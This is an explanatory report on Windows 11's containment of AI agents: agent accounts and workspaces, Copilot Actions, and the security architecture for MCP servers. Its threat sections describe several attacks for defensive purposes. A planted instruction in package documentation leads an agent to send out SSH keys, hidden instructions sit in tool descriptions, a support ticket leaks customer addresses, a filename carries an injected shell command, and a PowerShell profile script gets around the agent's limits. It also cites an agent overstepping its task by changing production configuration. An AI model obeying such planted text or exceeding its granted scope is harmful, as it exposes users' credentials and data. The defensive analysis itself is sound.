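# Microsoft's operating-system-level containment for AI agents in Windows 11

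## What a coding agent can reach on Windows, and what it means to contain it

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions, such as running commands or clicking in apps, to reach a goal the user sets. On a personal computer, it works among the user's files, passwords and signed-in services. In 2025 and 2026 Microsoft announced several ways for Windows 11 to contain agents, meaning the operating system limits what an agent can access, whatever actions the model chooses. The agent workspace gives an agent its own account and desktop. A separate security architecture governs MCP servers, programs that offer tools to agents through the open Model Context Protocol (MCP). Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), the most recent addition, restrict the file and network access of code an agent runs.

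Command-line coding agents, such as OpenAI's Codex CLI, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, are a hard case for all of these. A developer starts the agent in a terminal, and it reads and edits code and runs shell commands, by default with the developer's own rights. Its ability to run almost anything makes it useful but also difficult to contain.

### From a request to a running process

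The agent is an ordinary program on the developer's machine, and the model behind it usually runs in the cloud. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how they work together. The agent puts the user's request into a prompt with standing instructions and a list of available tools, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the agent performs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a final message. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

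The shell is the most important tool here. In Codex, a shell call consists of little more than a command, a working directory and a time limit, and the command can be anything the machine will execute. OpenAI's *Local shell*, a guide for developers who build such a loop themselves, warns that running arbitrary shell commands can be dangerous and advises developers to sandbox every command (run it in an environment with reduced permissions) or check it against strict lists first.

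Every running process on Windows carries an access token, a record of the account it acts for and the privileges it holds. Suppose a web developer called Dana opens a terminal and starts a coding agent from it. The terminal has a token for Dana's account, and by default each new process receives the rights of the process that started it. So the agent acts as Dana, and so do the shell it opens, the package manager that the shell starts, and any install script that comes with a downloaded package. Neither Dana nor the model may ever have looked at the code in that script. Wiesen, an OpenAI engineer who worked on the Codex sandbox for Windows, writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Codex by default "can do everything the user can do". Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* likewise describes a user-directed coding agent as running in the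 user's own session.

### Accounts, sessions and security boundaries

Windows controls access to files mainly by account. Each account has a security identifier, and each file or folder has an access control list (ACL) that names the accounts and groups that may read, change or execute it. When a process tries to open a file, Windows compares the process's token with the list. It normally does not consider which program the process is running. An ACL that lets Dana read her private keys therefore lets her agent read them too.

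Dana can't solve this by editing the list, because an entry that denies her account the right to change a file would also stop her text editor from changing it. She also owns the file, so any process running under her account could ordinarily remove the entry.

ACLs work well for separating users. Each user has a profile, a folder under `C:\Users` that holds documents, settings and often installed tools, and by default one standard account cannot read another's profile. ACLs also protect the system. Changing anything in `C:\Program Files` takes administrator rights, which a terminal opened in the usual way lacks, so an agent that goes astray will probably not wreck Windows. This is of limited help to a developer, because her own account can access her source code and keys.

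A session is the environment that Windows creates at sign-in, with its own desktop, clipboard, input and processes. Two people signed in to the same PC each have their own. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) lists faked windows, injected keystrokes and mouse clicks, and data leaks between sessions as threats that this separation helps protect against. An agent started in Dana's terminal runs inside her session, so the separation doesn't protect her from it. If she has just copied a password, the agent can run a command that reads it from the clipboard.

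Microsoft commits to defending some of these separations, which it calls security boundaries, and treats a way through one as a vulnerability. A 2018 draft of the company's policy, quoted by the security news site Threatpost, defined a boundary as a "logical separation" that keeps the code and data of one part of a system apart from those of another part that is trusted more or less. The draft listed eight boundaries, including the process, the session and the virtual machine. When someone reports a flaw, Microsoft asks whether it violates the goal or intent of a boundary or security feature, and whether it is severe enough to justify a fix.

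By this definition, a coding agent that reads its user's private key is not exploiting a vulnerability, because it runs as the user, in the user's session, and opens a file that the user may open. No update will prevent this. Containing the agent means adding a separation that Windows does not have by default.

### A mistaken command and a planted instruction

A simpler danger is that the agent makes a mistake without being attacked. *Microsoft Execution Containers*, a Microsoft post of 7 October 2026, describes a coding agent asked to update a website. The agent may conclude that the fastest way to finish is to change the production server's configuration, and break the live site by doing so. Microsoft points out that this step can be reasonable from the agent's perspective and still go beyond what the developer meant to allow.

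In prompt injection, an attacker without access to the machine plants text in a file, web page or screen that an agent treats as an instruction. Microsoft calls this cross-prompt injection, or XPIA. In the loop that Bolin describes, whatever a command prints goes into the next prompt, so when the agent opens the documentation of a downloaded package, the model receives a stranger's text along with Dana's request. If that text includes an instruction to read a key file and send it to some address, the model may request a command that does so, and the agent will run it as Dana. Security researchers call this a confused deputy attack because the attacker has no rights on the machine and uses those of a program that has them.

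How much harm an injection does depends on what the agent can do. According to Microsoft's *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025), an injection in a simple chat app might lead to a jailbreak or leak stored data, but with tools attached through MCP, it could let an attacker run code of their choice on the machine. A command-line coding agent comes with a tool for running code. Two other risks listed in the post also fit coding agents closely: agents with full user privileges may expose credentials, and without isolation a compromised agent can affect the entire user session.

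Both dangers call for the same kind of remedy, because a limit on what a process may do applies whether the command came from a mistake or from an attacker. Microsoft assumes that an agent will eventually do the wrong thing, either because of malicious text planted in a log or through its own error. A written instruction cannot guarantee otherwise, and an agent can bypass a control within its reach with a single tool call. The October post states the principle as "An agent cannot be its own security authority." *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Jaloza, 2026) reports that Microsoft applied this approach to its Azure SRE Agent, which operates cloud services, by moving control out of the model and into the software environment around it.

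Approval prompts do not contain a coding agent, because they come from the agent itself, an approved command still runs with all of Dana's rights, and a person facing hundreds of prompts will be tempted to approve them without checking. Agents could run their commands in ready-made system sandboxes on macOS (Seatbelt) and Linux (seccomp or bubblewrap), but Wiesen found no direct counterpart in Windows, where Codex users at first had to approve nearly every command or let everything run.

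Containment does not make the agent's work correct. If Dana's agent writes a security hole into the website's code, it does so inside the folder where it is supposed to write, and only a review of the code will catch it.

### The standard task: updating a website

Microsoft's October example, with some detail added, is a good test case for every design. Dana asks a command-line coding agent to update a website and test the result. The agent has to change files in the repository, the folder that holds the site's source code. It also has to run build tools that she installed in her own profile through npm, the package manager for JavaScript, and download more packages. It should read the production server's configuration file to see how the site is deployed, but it must not change that file, because the next deployment would carry the change to the live site. The job doesn't require her SSH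 keys, which log her in to servers and code-hosting services.

| What | Where | What the task calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | `C:\Users\dana\source\repos\website` | Read and write |
| Build tools | `C:\Users\dana\AppData\Roaming\npm` | Read and run |
| Packages | The public npm registry, over the internet | Download |
| Server configuration | `C:\Users\dana\deploy\production\web.config` | Read only |
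| SSH keys | `C:\Users\dana\.ssh` | No access |

In this ordinary layout, everything on the machine that the task needs is in the same profile as the keys, the one thing the agent must not touch. Allowing access to the whole profile would expose the keys, while blocking it would cut the agent off from the build tools and the repository. Useful containment therefore has to set permissions within the profile, folder by folder and in one case file by file. Administrators face the same problem on company machines. Microsoft's *A guide to governing local AI agents with Intune*, written for users of its device-management service, gives the example of allowing an agent into a project repository while denying it access to a credentials folder.

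### Five tests

Five questions follow from the task, and they apply to any form of containment.

1. Does it hold shell commands and their child processes? The agent program does little of the work itself. Wiesen ran into this with Windows Firewall, where a rule against `codex.exe` would have left the Git and Python processes it started free to use the network. Tools can also reach an agent by another route. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox covers the shell tool that Codex provides, and that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

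2. Does it limit writes? The agent should be able to change the repository and should fail when it tries to change `web.config`. An allowed folder may need exceptions inside it. Wiesen's first Windows prototype made the repository writable but withheld the `.git` folder within it. That is a sensible precaution, because Git can keep scripts there that run later, when the developer herself commits a change, with her full rights.

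3. Does it limit reads, credentials included? Stealing a key takes no write access at all. This test is easy to neglect, since a build legitimately reads from all over the disk and broad read access saves trouble. Codex's default mode, as Wiesen describes it, confines writes to the working folder but allows reads almost anywhere. A coding agent can thus run in a real sandbox and still be able to open `C:\Users\dana\.ssh`.

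4. Does it limit the network? Without such a limit, malicious code can send out whatever it has read. The limit also has to bind programs that do not cooperate. Wiesen's prototype set environment variables that pointed web traffic at a dead address, which stopped many ordinary tools, but any program could ignore the variables and open a connection of its own. The standard task adds a complication: it needs the package registry, so a plain on-off switch would either block the download or open the whole internet. Even an approved destination may accept uploads, which is one reason to test reads separately.

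5. Do the build tools still work? Wiesen turned down AppContainer, an existing Windows sandbox with a real operating-system boundary, because it suits apps that know in advance exactly what they need. A coding agent calls on shells, Git, Python, package managers and whatever else the job turns out to require. Small things can break a build. By default npm keeps a cache of downloads under `C:\Users\dana\AppData\Local`, outside the repository, and a strict rule on writes may stop an installation there.

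The fifth test conflicts with the other four. A container that blocks everything passes the first four but fails the fifth, because Dana would find it useless and would soon turn it off. The fifth is also the hardest to judge from a description, because it depends on the particular tools and how much work it takes to grant each one the access it needs.

### The announcements in order

Microsoft announced the security architecture for MCP servers on 19 May 2025, at its Build developer conference. On 16 October 2025, Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) introduced agent accounts and the agent workspace as the basis for an experimental agent that clicks and types in apps. On 18 November 2025, Microsoft opened MCP support and a Windows registry of MCP servers to public preview, and the agent workspace to private preview (*Ignite 2025*, 2025). Makers of coding agents were meanwhile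 building their own defences. OpenAI published Wiesen's account on 13 May 2026, according to Daniel Vaughan's *Inside the Codex Windows Sandbox* (2026). Microsoft announced an early preview of MXC on 2 June 2026 and made it generally available on 7 October 2026. Two days later, Millward's *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (2026) reported that policies for administrators would come "soon". Microsoft published its guide to those policies on 17 November 2026.

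## Agent accounts and the agent workspace

In October 2025 Microsoft proposed that an AI agent should act under its own account instead of the account of the person who set the task. This agent account is a separate standard account on the PC, without administrator rights. The agent works under it in a contained environment called an agent workspace. In the first preview, the workspace was a separate Windows session with its own desktop, running alongside the user's. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), the support page for the design, each agent has its own workspace and permissions, so sharing a folder with one agent does not give other agents access to it.

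The account determines which files the agent may open. The session keeps the agent away from the user's windows, keystrokes and clipboard.

### Copilot Actions and its second desktop

The first agent built for the workspace was Copilot Actions, an experimental part of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. It operates apps through the screen, and Microsoft says it uses "vision and advanced reasoning to click, type and scroll like a human would". An earlier version, announced in May 2025, worked only on the web. Microsoft's *Copilot Actions* describes it as operating a browser in the cloud, which the user could take over when a site required payment details. The Windows version was also to work on local files, using the apps already on the PC.

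A Windows desktop has one mouse pointer and sends keystrokes to one active window. If the agent shared Dana's desktop, she would have to stop working while it ran. Otherwise, if she moved a window at the wrong moment, the agent could click the wrong button, and her typing could end up in the agent's form. Windows Central's *Shout ‘Hey Copilot’ to unlock AI features on Windows 11* presents the separate desktop mainly as a convenience, because it lets the agent finish a task without getting in the user's way.

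A separate desktop also improves security, because an agent that works from the screen takes in whatever is on it. On Dana's desktop, an open bank statement or a chat message that popped up over a spreadsheet would become part of the agent's input. On its own desktop, the agent sees the windows of its own task. A planted instruction can still reach it through a document or web page it opens, but a stranger can't inject one just by sending Dana a message.

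A command-line coding agent gains much less from a second desktop, since a shell command needs neither a pointer nor a visible window.

### One task from start to finish

Suppose Dana wants an agent to total the forty PDF invoices in her Downloads folder and put the results in a spreadsheet. An administrator of the PC must first turn on "Experimental agentic features", under System > AI components in the Settings app. The setting is off by default, and turning it on enables it for everyone who uses the machine. *Enable or Disable Experimental Agentic Features in Windows 11*, a forum tutorial by Brink, shows that the switch sets a single registry value for a Windows service called IsoEnvBroker. The setting first appeared in build 26220.7262, a test version for Windows Insiders, the members of Microsoft's public testing programme.

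Windows creates agent accounts only after someone enables the feature. Dana then opens the Copilot app, chooses "Take Action", attaches the folder and describes the job in her own words. Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows* (2025) explains that Copilot takes a few moments to create a desktop. It then starts work. In this second session, the agent opens a PDF reader and a spreadsheet program, reads from the PDF and types into the spreadsheet. Both programs run under the agent account, so the limits on the agent also apply to them.

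By default, the agent can use the apps installed for all users of the PC. If Dana installed her spreadsheet program only for herself, the agent won't have it. An administrator can keep an app from agents by installing it only for particular people, or can install an app for only one agent. A browser the agent opens should also lack Dana's saved sign-ins, because browsers keep those in the user's profile.

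While the agent works, Dana can follow its progress, review its actions and take over at any point. Copilot Actions may also prompt her for approval before a sensitive step. This safeguard is weaker than the others because it depends on the agent identifying the step as sensitive, whereas the account's limits apply even if the agent doesn't request approval.

Two bugs on Microsoft's list of known issues show that Windows treats the agent as another user. The PC will not sleep while a Copilot conversation is active, and anyone who tries to shut down the PC may see a warning that someone else is still using it.

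### What the agent account can open

Unless it is granted more access, an agent account has about the same access to Dana's files as a housemate's account on the same PC. The access control list (ACL) on her profile does not name the agent account. To let the agent work on her files, Windows grants its account access to particular folders, and the change appears in each folder's access control settings.

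The six folders are Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. These are "known folders", which means Windows tracks their locations, so the agent can find them even if the user has moved them to another drive (Windows Latest, 2025). The agent can't access the rest of the profile unless the user authorises it. That includes Dana's SSH keys in `.ssh` and the `AppData` folder, where browsers and many other apps keep their data.

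An agent account can also open anything that every signed-in account on the PC can open. Microsoft's example is the public user profile, a folder for sharing files between users. By default, a new folder directly under `C:\` also inherits permissions that let all authenticated users change its contents, so the agent could open a backup that Dana once copied to `C:\backup` without her granting it access.

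ACLs apply to every program the agent starts. If the agent runs a malicious macro in a spreadsheet, the macro runs with the agent account's rights, so it can't read `.ssh`. Microsoft's October post and its support page describe no comparable limit on network access, so a macro that can read a file in Documents can presumably also send it over the network.

An agent's access ends when the user denies it or an administrator turns the whole feature off. Neither step recovers files the agent has already sent out. Microsoft's *Policy CSP WindowsAI* lists a separate setting that lets company administrators force agent workspaces on, force them off or leave the choice to the user. The setting applies to the Enterprise and Education editions of Windows but not Pro.

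### The folder rules changed during the preview

Microsoft's descriptions of folder access were not always consistent. In its October post, Microsoft promised that an agent would get access only to resources the user explicitly permitted, "like your local files". Later in the post, it said Copilot Actions would have access to known folders during the preview and would need the user's authorisation only for data outside them. The first version of Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* listed no folders and said only that agents "typically" get access to known folders or to specific shared ones.

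Microsoft was blunter in its November wording, which Brink's tutorial preserves. Once the setting was on, an agent that needed files in the user's profile received read and write access to all six folders. A user could limit this only by turning the setting off, which disabled every other agent too. But another line on the page said that apps "request and get" access, which suggests that someone could refuse. Microsoft added to the uncertainty on 18 November by announcing that Windows would always ask for consent the first time an agent needed files.

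By December, the support page said that from preview build 26100.7344 on, Windows asks the user by default when an agent requests files in the six folders. Each agent has a settings page with three options: "Allow always", "Ask every time" and "Never allow". Windows Latest (2025) reported the change that month and noted that the earlier documentation had been unclear. The documentation is still somewhat unclear, because Microsoft kept the November sentences about turning off the whole feature on the same page as the new options.

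This is an improvement for Dana, since she can refuse one agent and keep another. But the options still cover all six folders together, so she can't open Downloads for the invoice job and keep Documents closed. Microsoft also mentions no read-only option, so an agent that only needs to read invoices could delete them. "Allow always" meets none of the three requirements Microsoft sets elsewhere on the page, that an agent's privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound".

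### Four principles and what each one changes

In its October post, Microsoft set out four principles that agents must meet to use the new Windows features. The operating system enforces some of these principles much more than others.

Most of the design depends on agents having their own accounts. Windows can then give the agent different rights from Dana's, and she shares a folder with it as she would with a relative who uses the same PC. Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025) explains that Windows also attributes everything done in the workspace to the agent's identity, so administrators can follow it with their usual account and event-log tools. If a file disappears from Documents, they should be able to tell whether Dana or the agent deleted it.

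Under the principle of limited privileges, an agent account starts with few permissions and gains more through grants that the user can revoke. Because it is a standard account, the agent can't change system settings that require an administrator, even if the user is one. According to the support page, an agent should never have more rights than the user who started it.

Microsoft's third principle, operational trust, requires any agent that integrates with Windows to be signed by a trusted source. The signature identifies the publisher and reveals later tampering with the program. Microsoft can also revoke a bad agent's certificate so that Windows blocks the agent across many machines. Signing does not prevent prompt injection, because an injected agent is still the genuine program and its signature remains valid while it does damage.

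Privacy-preserving design makes the least technical difference. Microsoft says Windows will support agents in collecting and processing data only for clearly defined purposes, in line with the company's privacy statement and Responsible AI Standard. The October post describes no specific mechanism for this. An ACL can keep an agent out of a folder, but it can't control what the agent's maker does with the contents of an invoice the agent has already read. Users depend on the maker's promises and the law to limit that use.

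The support page lists more principles, some of which are more goals than finished features. Windows should be able to verify an agent's activity with a tamper-evident audit log. Only an agent's owner should control it, and neither administrators nor the system itself should have special access. This would be a change for Windows, where an administrator can ordinarily take ownership of any other user's files.

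### Virtual machines, Windows Sandbox and a second user

The agent workspace runs on the same copy of Windows as the user's session, with the same kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, devices and access checks. This distinguishes it from a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer that runs its own copy of an operating system. It also differs from Windows Sandbox, a virtual machine that starts as a clean copy of Windows and deletes everything in it when the user closes it.

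| | Kernel | User's files | After closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent workspace | Shared with the user | Six known folders, with consent in later builds | Changes to the user's files remain |
| Windows Sandbox | Its own | None unless the user shares a folder | Everything inside is gone |
| Ordinary virtual machine | Its own | None unless the user shares a folder | The machine's disk remains |
| Second user | Shared with the first user | None in the first user's profile by default | The account and its files remain |

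Microsoft chose the session for efficiency. According to the support page, it is more efficient for common operations than a full virtual machine such as Windows Sandbox, and its memory and processor use rise and fall with the agent's activity. The session also suits Copilot Actions, which is useful because it can work with the apps and documents already on the PC. A fresh Windows Sandbox would not contain Dana's invoices or her spreadsheet program.

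However, an agent's mistakes in the workspace are permanent because it changes the user's original files. In Windows Sandbox, it would damage only a copy, unless the user had shared the original folder with it. It's FOSS, a site about open-source software, criticized agent accounts for persisting and keeping their access to the folders between sessions. It is less clear how long the accounts themselves last. Microsoft lists as a known issue that some company PCs keep leftover profiles for agent accounts after a Copilot Actions conversation closes, which suggests that Windows is supposed to delete those profiles.

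An agent account is most like an ordinary second user's account, and Microsoft compares sharing with an agent to sharing with family or coworkers. When two people switch users on a PC, one session waits in the background, but Dana and the agent work at the same time. She can also watch the agent's desktop and take over, and Windows offers to give the agent access to her own folders, which it would not do for another person's account.

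Microsoft extended the idea to the cloud with Windows 365 for Agents, which entered public preview in November 2025. It gives an agent a whole Cloud PC, a Windows machine in Microsoft's data centres, separate from the user's machine. For the local version, Microsoft promised that the workspace relies on "recognized security boundaries" that it will defend under its usual servicing policy. An escape from the agent's session should therefore count as a vulnerability, although a session is a weaker barrier than a virtual machine.

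### The warnings of November 2025

When Microsoft updated its support page on 17 November 2025, the press paid more attention to the warnings on it than to the design. Microsoft wrote that AI models "occasionally may hallucinate and produce unexpected outputs" and warned that prompt injection could lead to data theft or the installation of malware. At the time, Microsoft advised people to turn the feature on only if they understood the security implications. It had already published the warning about injection, almost word for word, in its October post.

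SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Highlights Security Risks Introduced by New Agentic AI Feature* mostly repeated Microsoft's own statements. Windows Latest was more critical, asking why Microsoft was testing agents in Windows 11 if they were risky enough to need separate accounts, isolated sessions and tamper-evident logs. It pointed to Recall, a Windows feature that takes regular screenshots of the user's activity, which Microsoft delayed and made optional after protests. It also mentioned that security researchers had already found that agents that work through graphical interfaces are vulnerable to indirect attacks. Still, it thought the architecture looked "smart" on paper and expected its success to depend on the execution.

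Ars Technica, quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Warns Its Windows AI Feature Brings Data Theft and Malware Risks*, made the more practical complaint that Microsoft had told users to understand the risks without explaining how to keep their devices from being compromised. The reporter asked for those details, and Microsoft declined to give them.

This gap seems to me all too common in security advice, but it matters more than usual here because the user has few good options. Dana can't inspect forty invoices for hidden instructions before the agent opens them, and doing so would remove most of her reason for using the agent.

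Parts of the user's profile are closed to the agent, so Slashdot's summary overstates its access in describing users as giving the AI "full access" to their personal files. Without the workspace, an agent compromised by injection would have all of Dana's rights, so warnings about injection are not an argument against containment.

But the six folders are a serious exception. For many people they hold nearly everything that matters, from tax returns to family photos. Write access to them also offers a way around the agent account's restrictions. When PowerShell, the Windows command shell, starts, it runs a profile script from the user's Documents folder if the settings allow scripts. An injected agent with access to Documents could put a script there. The next time Dana opened PowerShell, the script would run with her rights and could read her SSH keys. A program left on her desktop under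 a familiar name might work as well. In both cases Dana would run the code herself, so the attacker wouldn't have to break the boundary between the sessions.

In its public reply, Microsoft largely repeated that the feature is off by default, that the preview exists to gather feedback, and that more detailed controls will follow. The most concrete of these controls was the consent prompt for the known folders, which reduces the time an agent has access it doesn't need. The prompt can't help much when the agent needs Documents for its task and one of the files there contains the injected text.

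### From preview to late 2026

Copilot Actions began rolling out to Windows Insiders on 17 November 2025, everywhere except the European Economic Area. It was part of Copilot Labs, Microsoft's programme for early experiments, and started with a narrow set of uses, such as sorting photos or extracting information from a PDF. Microsoft soon gave the same name to a second feature, which edits text while the user shares a window with Copilot, and began calling the original agent "Copilot Actions for long-running tasks" to distinguish the two.

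In December, newer preview builds also began running agent connectors, the MCP servers registered with Windows, inside the workspace by default. There was little visible progress after that. In April 2026 Microsoft still listed the policy for agent workspaces as applying only to Windows Insider Preview builds, and in June its support page still described the workspace as a preview.

Microsoft began moving accounts to a new version of Copilot on 18 August 2026. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about retiring Copilot features* explains that Copilot Labs and its experiments become unavailable as each account moves. The page does not name Copilot Actions, but Actions was a Labs experiment, so it has very probably gone too, at least in its original form. Office Watch's *Microsoft Kills Copilot Podcasts and Labs* attributes the end of Labs to low use and to the lack of any reason for businesses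 to pay for it. The article draws on press reports of an internal memo by Copilot chief Jacob Andreou and does not give security as a reason.

*The AI built for work* (Rubino, 2026) presents the new Copilot as a strategic reset for Microsoft. This Copilot has a different agent for carrying out tasks, called Cowork, which creates documents, sends email and manages files. According to Brink's *Enable or Disable Copilot Cowork to Automatically Take Actions in Copilot app* (2026), Cowork asks permission by default before certain actions, including writing files, and always asks or hands control back for some others, such as payments and deletions. These approvals happen inside the app, and Microsoft does not seem to have publicly tied Cowork to the agent workspace.

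Microsoft appears to have announced neither a general release of the workspace nor its cancellation. In *Microsoft Building Windows 11 for hybrid intelligence*, published on 7 October 2026, the company presented MXC as the way to contain agents on Windows and wrote that Copilot "will be able to" act on the user's PC, with permission, at some later point. In October 2025 Microsoft promised that support for Entra, its identity service for organisations, was "coming soon" to agent accounts. A year later, *Microsoft Execution Containers* still said that Entra would "soon" help distinguish an agent's activity from its user's. MXC still offers a separate account paired with a separate session, as one of several kinds of container that a developer can choose.

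## The security architecture for MCP servers

The agent workspace was built for agents that work through apps on a screen. Agents also use tools that other programs offer, usually through MCP, which Anthropic introduced in late 2024. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts downloads of the protocol's development kits at more than 400 million a month, four times the rate at the start of the year.

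Microsoft announced a security architecture in May 2025 in which Windows would route every call to an MCP server through a proxy, ask the user for approval, list only servers that met certain requirements, and run those servers with few privileges.

### From a tool description to a tool call

MCP has three roles. The host is the app the user uses, such as a code editor or a coding agent. A client inside the host manages the connection to a server, and the server offers tools. A server can be a small program on the user's own PC.

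An MCP server gives each tool a name, a short plain-language description and a schema that lists the tool's inputs. For example, the File Explorer server that comes with Windows has a tool called `get_file_details`, which takes a file path and returns details such as the file's size and creation time.

Suppose Dana asks her agent when she received a certain invoice. The client first requests the server's list of tools. The host puts the descriptions into the prompt, together with Dana's question, and sends it to the model. The model picks `get_file_details` and supplies the path. The client then sends the server a request, which in its simplest form looks like this:

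```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "get_file_details",
            "arguments": {"path": "C:\\Users\\dana\\Documents\\invoice.pdf"}}}
```

The server runs its own code and returns the results, which the host adds to the next prompt. So the model receives both tool descriptions and results from the server, and the descriptions arrive before the agent calls any tool.

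The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification defines two standard ways to carry these messages. With stdio, the client launches the server as a subprocess, writes requests to its standard input and reads replies from its standard output, the text channels that a program gets when it starts. Streamable HTTP works over a web connection and suits a remote server, such as one a software company runs for its customers.

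A local server of the first kind is a child process of the agent, so by default it has the agent's rights, which are usually Dana's. A remote server has no process on her PC and can't open her files, but it receives whatever the agent sends it, and its replies enter the prompt like any other server's.

### The threats Microsoft named

Microsoft's announcement listed eight threats, the first of which was prompt injection. Tools make prompt injection more dangerous because a planted instruction can combine them. Suppose Dana's agent can read support tickets through one server and query the customer database through another. A stranger files a ticket with an instruction to look up all customers and paste their addresses into the reply. If the agent obeys, it leaks the addresses even though both servers work as designed.

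Microsoft used the term "tool poisoning" broadly, for unvetted or low-quality servers that expose dangerous functions or help an attacker gain privileges. Security researchers usually mean something narrower, an instruction hidden in a tool's description. For example, a weather tool's description might include an instruction to first read `C:\Users\dana\.ssh\id_ed25519` and put the contents in a field called "notes", while Dana sees a weather forecast. This can work even if the agent never calls the weather tool, because the description is in the prompt and can affect how the model uses other tools. A server can also start out with a harmless description and change it once people trust it.

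Command injection is an older kind of programming error. A server that resizes images might insert a file name into a shell command without checking it. If the model, misled by planted text, passes the name `logo.png & whoami`, the shell runs `whoami` as a second command. That command only prints the account name, but an attacker would use a more harmful one.

The damage an injected command can do depends on containment, and Microsoft listed the lack of containment as a threat in its own right. The image server needs only one folder of pictures, but if it runs as Dana, the injected command can also read her SSH keys and her clipboard. Credential leakage, another threat Microsoft listed, has much the same cause. A server for the company database needs a password, and any other program that runs as Dana can probably read the file that holds it.

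Authentication was a weakness of the protocol at the time. Microsoft pointed out that OAuth, a common standard for giving a program access to a service without sharing a password, was optional in MCP, and that developers were improvising. A server that listens on a network port without checking who is calling may respond to requests from any program on the PC and, if misconfigured, from other machines on the same network.

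The last two threats concern how servers are written and distributed. Developers were writing many of them quickly and with little security review. A public list without vetting could also spread malware, for instance through a copy of a popular server whose name differs by one letter.

### The proxy

Microsoft's first control was a proxy, a Windows program that sits between client and server. In May 2025 the company promised that the proxy would carry "all MCP client-server interactions", so Windows could check permissions and keep records in one place.

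Origin's *ODR* (2026), a security company's analysis of a preview version, describes how Windows puts a proxy between a host and an MCP server. ODR is the on-device registry, the Windows list of MCP servers, and `odr.exe` is the program that manages it. When an app registers a server, Windows changes the start command in the server's entry. A host that follows the entry launches `odr.exe mcp --proxy` with the server's identifier, and `odr.exe` then launches the server. The host still talks to a local program over stdio, so it needs no special way of communicating. The proxy runs under the user's account, the server runs under a different one, and every message between host and server passes through the proxy.

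Before `odr.exe` connects a client to a server, it identifies the calling program by checking its process, parent processes, signing certificate and app package. A fixed list rules out Command Prompt, PowerShell, File Explorer and the Windows sign-in process as clients, presumably because approval for a shell would cover everything run from it. The proxy then checks the machine's policies and the user's earlier decisions. Windows logs the outcome with the names of the client and server. Origin found about two dozen other kinds of log event, including one for tool calls.

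The proxy is a good solution to the authentication gap for local servers. A server behind it doesn't need its own way to identify callers, and an administrator can find out afterwards which agent called it.

The proxy does much less against prompt injection. When a planted instruction causes the model to call a tool, the request still comes from the right client in the right format. A poisoned tool description is likewise a valid reply to a valid request. Microsoft's May 2025 roadmap listed defences aimed at message content, such as validation with two language models, as future work. The proxy also carries only MCP messages, so data that a server sends over its own internet connection does not pass through the proxy.

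### Approval by the user

Microsoft originally planned to require users to approve each pair of client and tool, and to let them limit approval to particular resources. Dana could have let her editor use a tool that looks up file details but not one that deletes files.

Access control in the preview was coarser. The access check that Origin traced takes the user, the client and the server as inputs, but not the tool. If the user has not yet decided, Windows shows a prompt naming the client program and the server, and stores the answer in a database. This suggests that one approval covers all of a server's tools, although Origin examined an early version and Microsoft may have changed it since.

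Servers need a separate permission to access files. A server's package must declare which known folders it needs, and Windows then asks the user for consent. But Microsoft's documentation on containment says that these permissions "are granted for the host and not per server". Suppose an expenses server requests access to Documents to find receipts, and Dana agrees. Any other server that the same host uses can then read Documents too, including a weather server whose package didn't declare it. This removes much of the benefit of making each server declare the folders it needs.

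Approval protects Dana against a program that tries to use a server without her knowledge, and it gives her a chance to notice a server she doesn't recognise. It does not help once she has approved a server. In the support-ticket case, she had already approved both servers, so the injected request would not trigger a new prompt. She would also have difficulty spotting tool poisoning, because the prompt that Origin saw showed the server's name, while the hidden instruction would be in a description that normally only the model reads.

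### The registry and its entry requirements

The third control decides which servers agents can find. Microsoft set five requirements for entry to the registry in May 2025:

1. The developer must sign the server's code.
2. The server must not change its tool definitions while it runs.
3. The interfaces that the server exposes must undergo security testing.
4. The server must have a package identity, a name that Windows can verify.
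5. The server must declare the privileges it needs.

To meet the second requirement, developers have to include a full copy of the server's tool list in its manifest, the file that describes the server to Windows. Microsoft's *Register an MCP server with an MCP bundle* explains that the list must exactly match what the server returns at run time, including the descriptions and schemas. If a developer rewords one description without updating the manifest, the server will no longer run in the default mode. The copy also lets a host read the tool list without starting the server, which avoids a delay and sometimes a consent prompt. A security team could inspect the descriptions in the same way.

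Microsoft wrote that the requirements would prevent "classes of attack like tool poisoning". They would prevent attacks in which a server changes its description after gaining people's trust, but not those in which the description was malicious from the start, because the manifest and the server would match.

A developer who releases a server must sign it with a certificate from an authority in Microsoft's Trusted Root Program, according to Microsoft's *Register an MCP server from an app with package identity*. As with agents, the signature makes copies harder to pass off as the original and lets Microsoft block a bad publisher, but it is not evidence of the code's quality.

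In November 2025, Microsoft set out entry criteria for the preview that covered packaging, signing, declared capabilities and containment, but not security testing. The technical requirements in the documentation don't mention testing either. A signed server that is vulnerable to command injection can therefore qualify. Testing would have been the best defence against this, since a tester could try a file name with an ampersand in it.

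The protocol has also changed since Microsoft designed the check. Microsoft's sample manifest uses a protocol version from June 2025 and declares the server's answer to `initialize`, the opening handshake in which client and server used to exchange versions and capabilities. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification of 28 July removed this handshake, and each request now carries that information. Microsoft would have to adapt that part of the check for servers that follow the new version. The specification also no longer allows a server's tool list to vary from one connection to the next, which suits Windows well.

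### Isolation of the running server

The fourth control assumes that some servers will be faulty or malicious in spite of the others. Windows runs a contained server in a separate session under an agent account, the same combination that the agent workspace uses. Microsoft's documentation sets out what this means:

| A contained server cannot directly reach | A contained server can |
|---|---|
| The user's files, unless the user agrees | Read and change the agent account's own files |
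| The user's settings, registry entries and credentials | Read and change the agent account's own registry entries |
| The apps and windows the user has open | Run other programs in the agent's session |
| The user's session, by running programs that modify it | Access the internet |

The registry in this table is the Windows settings database, which has nothing to do with the list of MCP servers.

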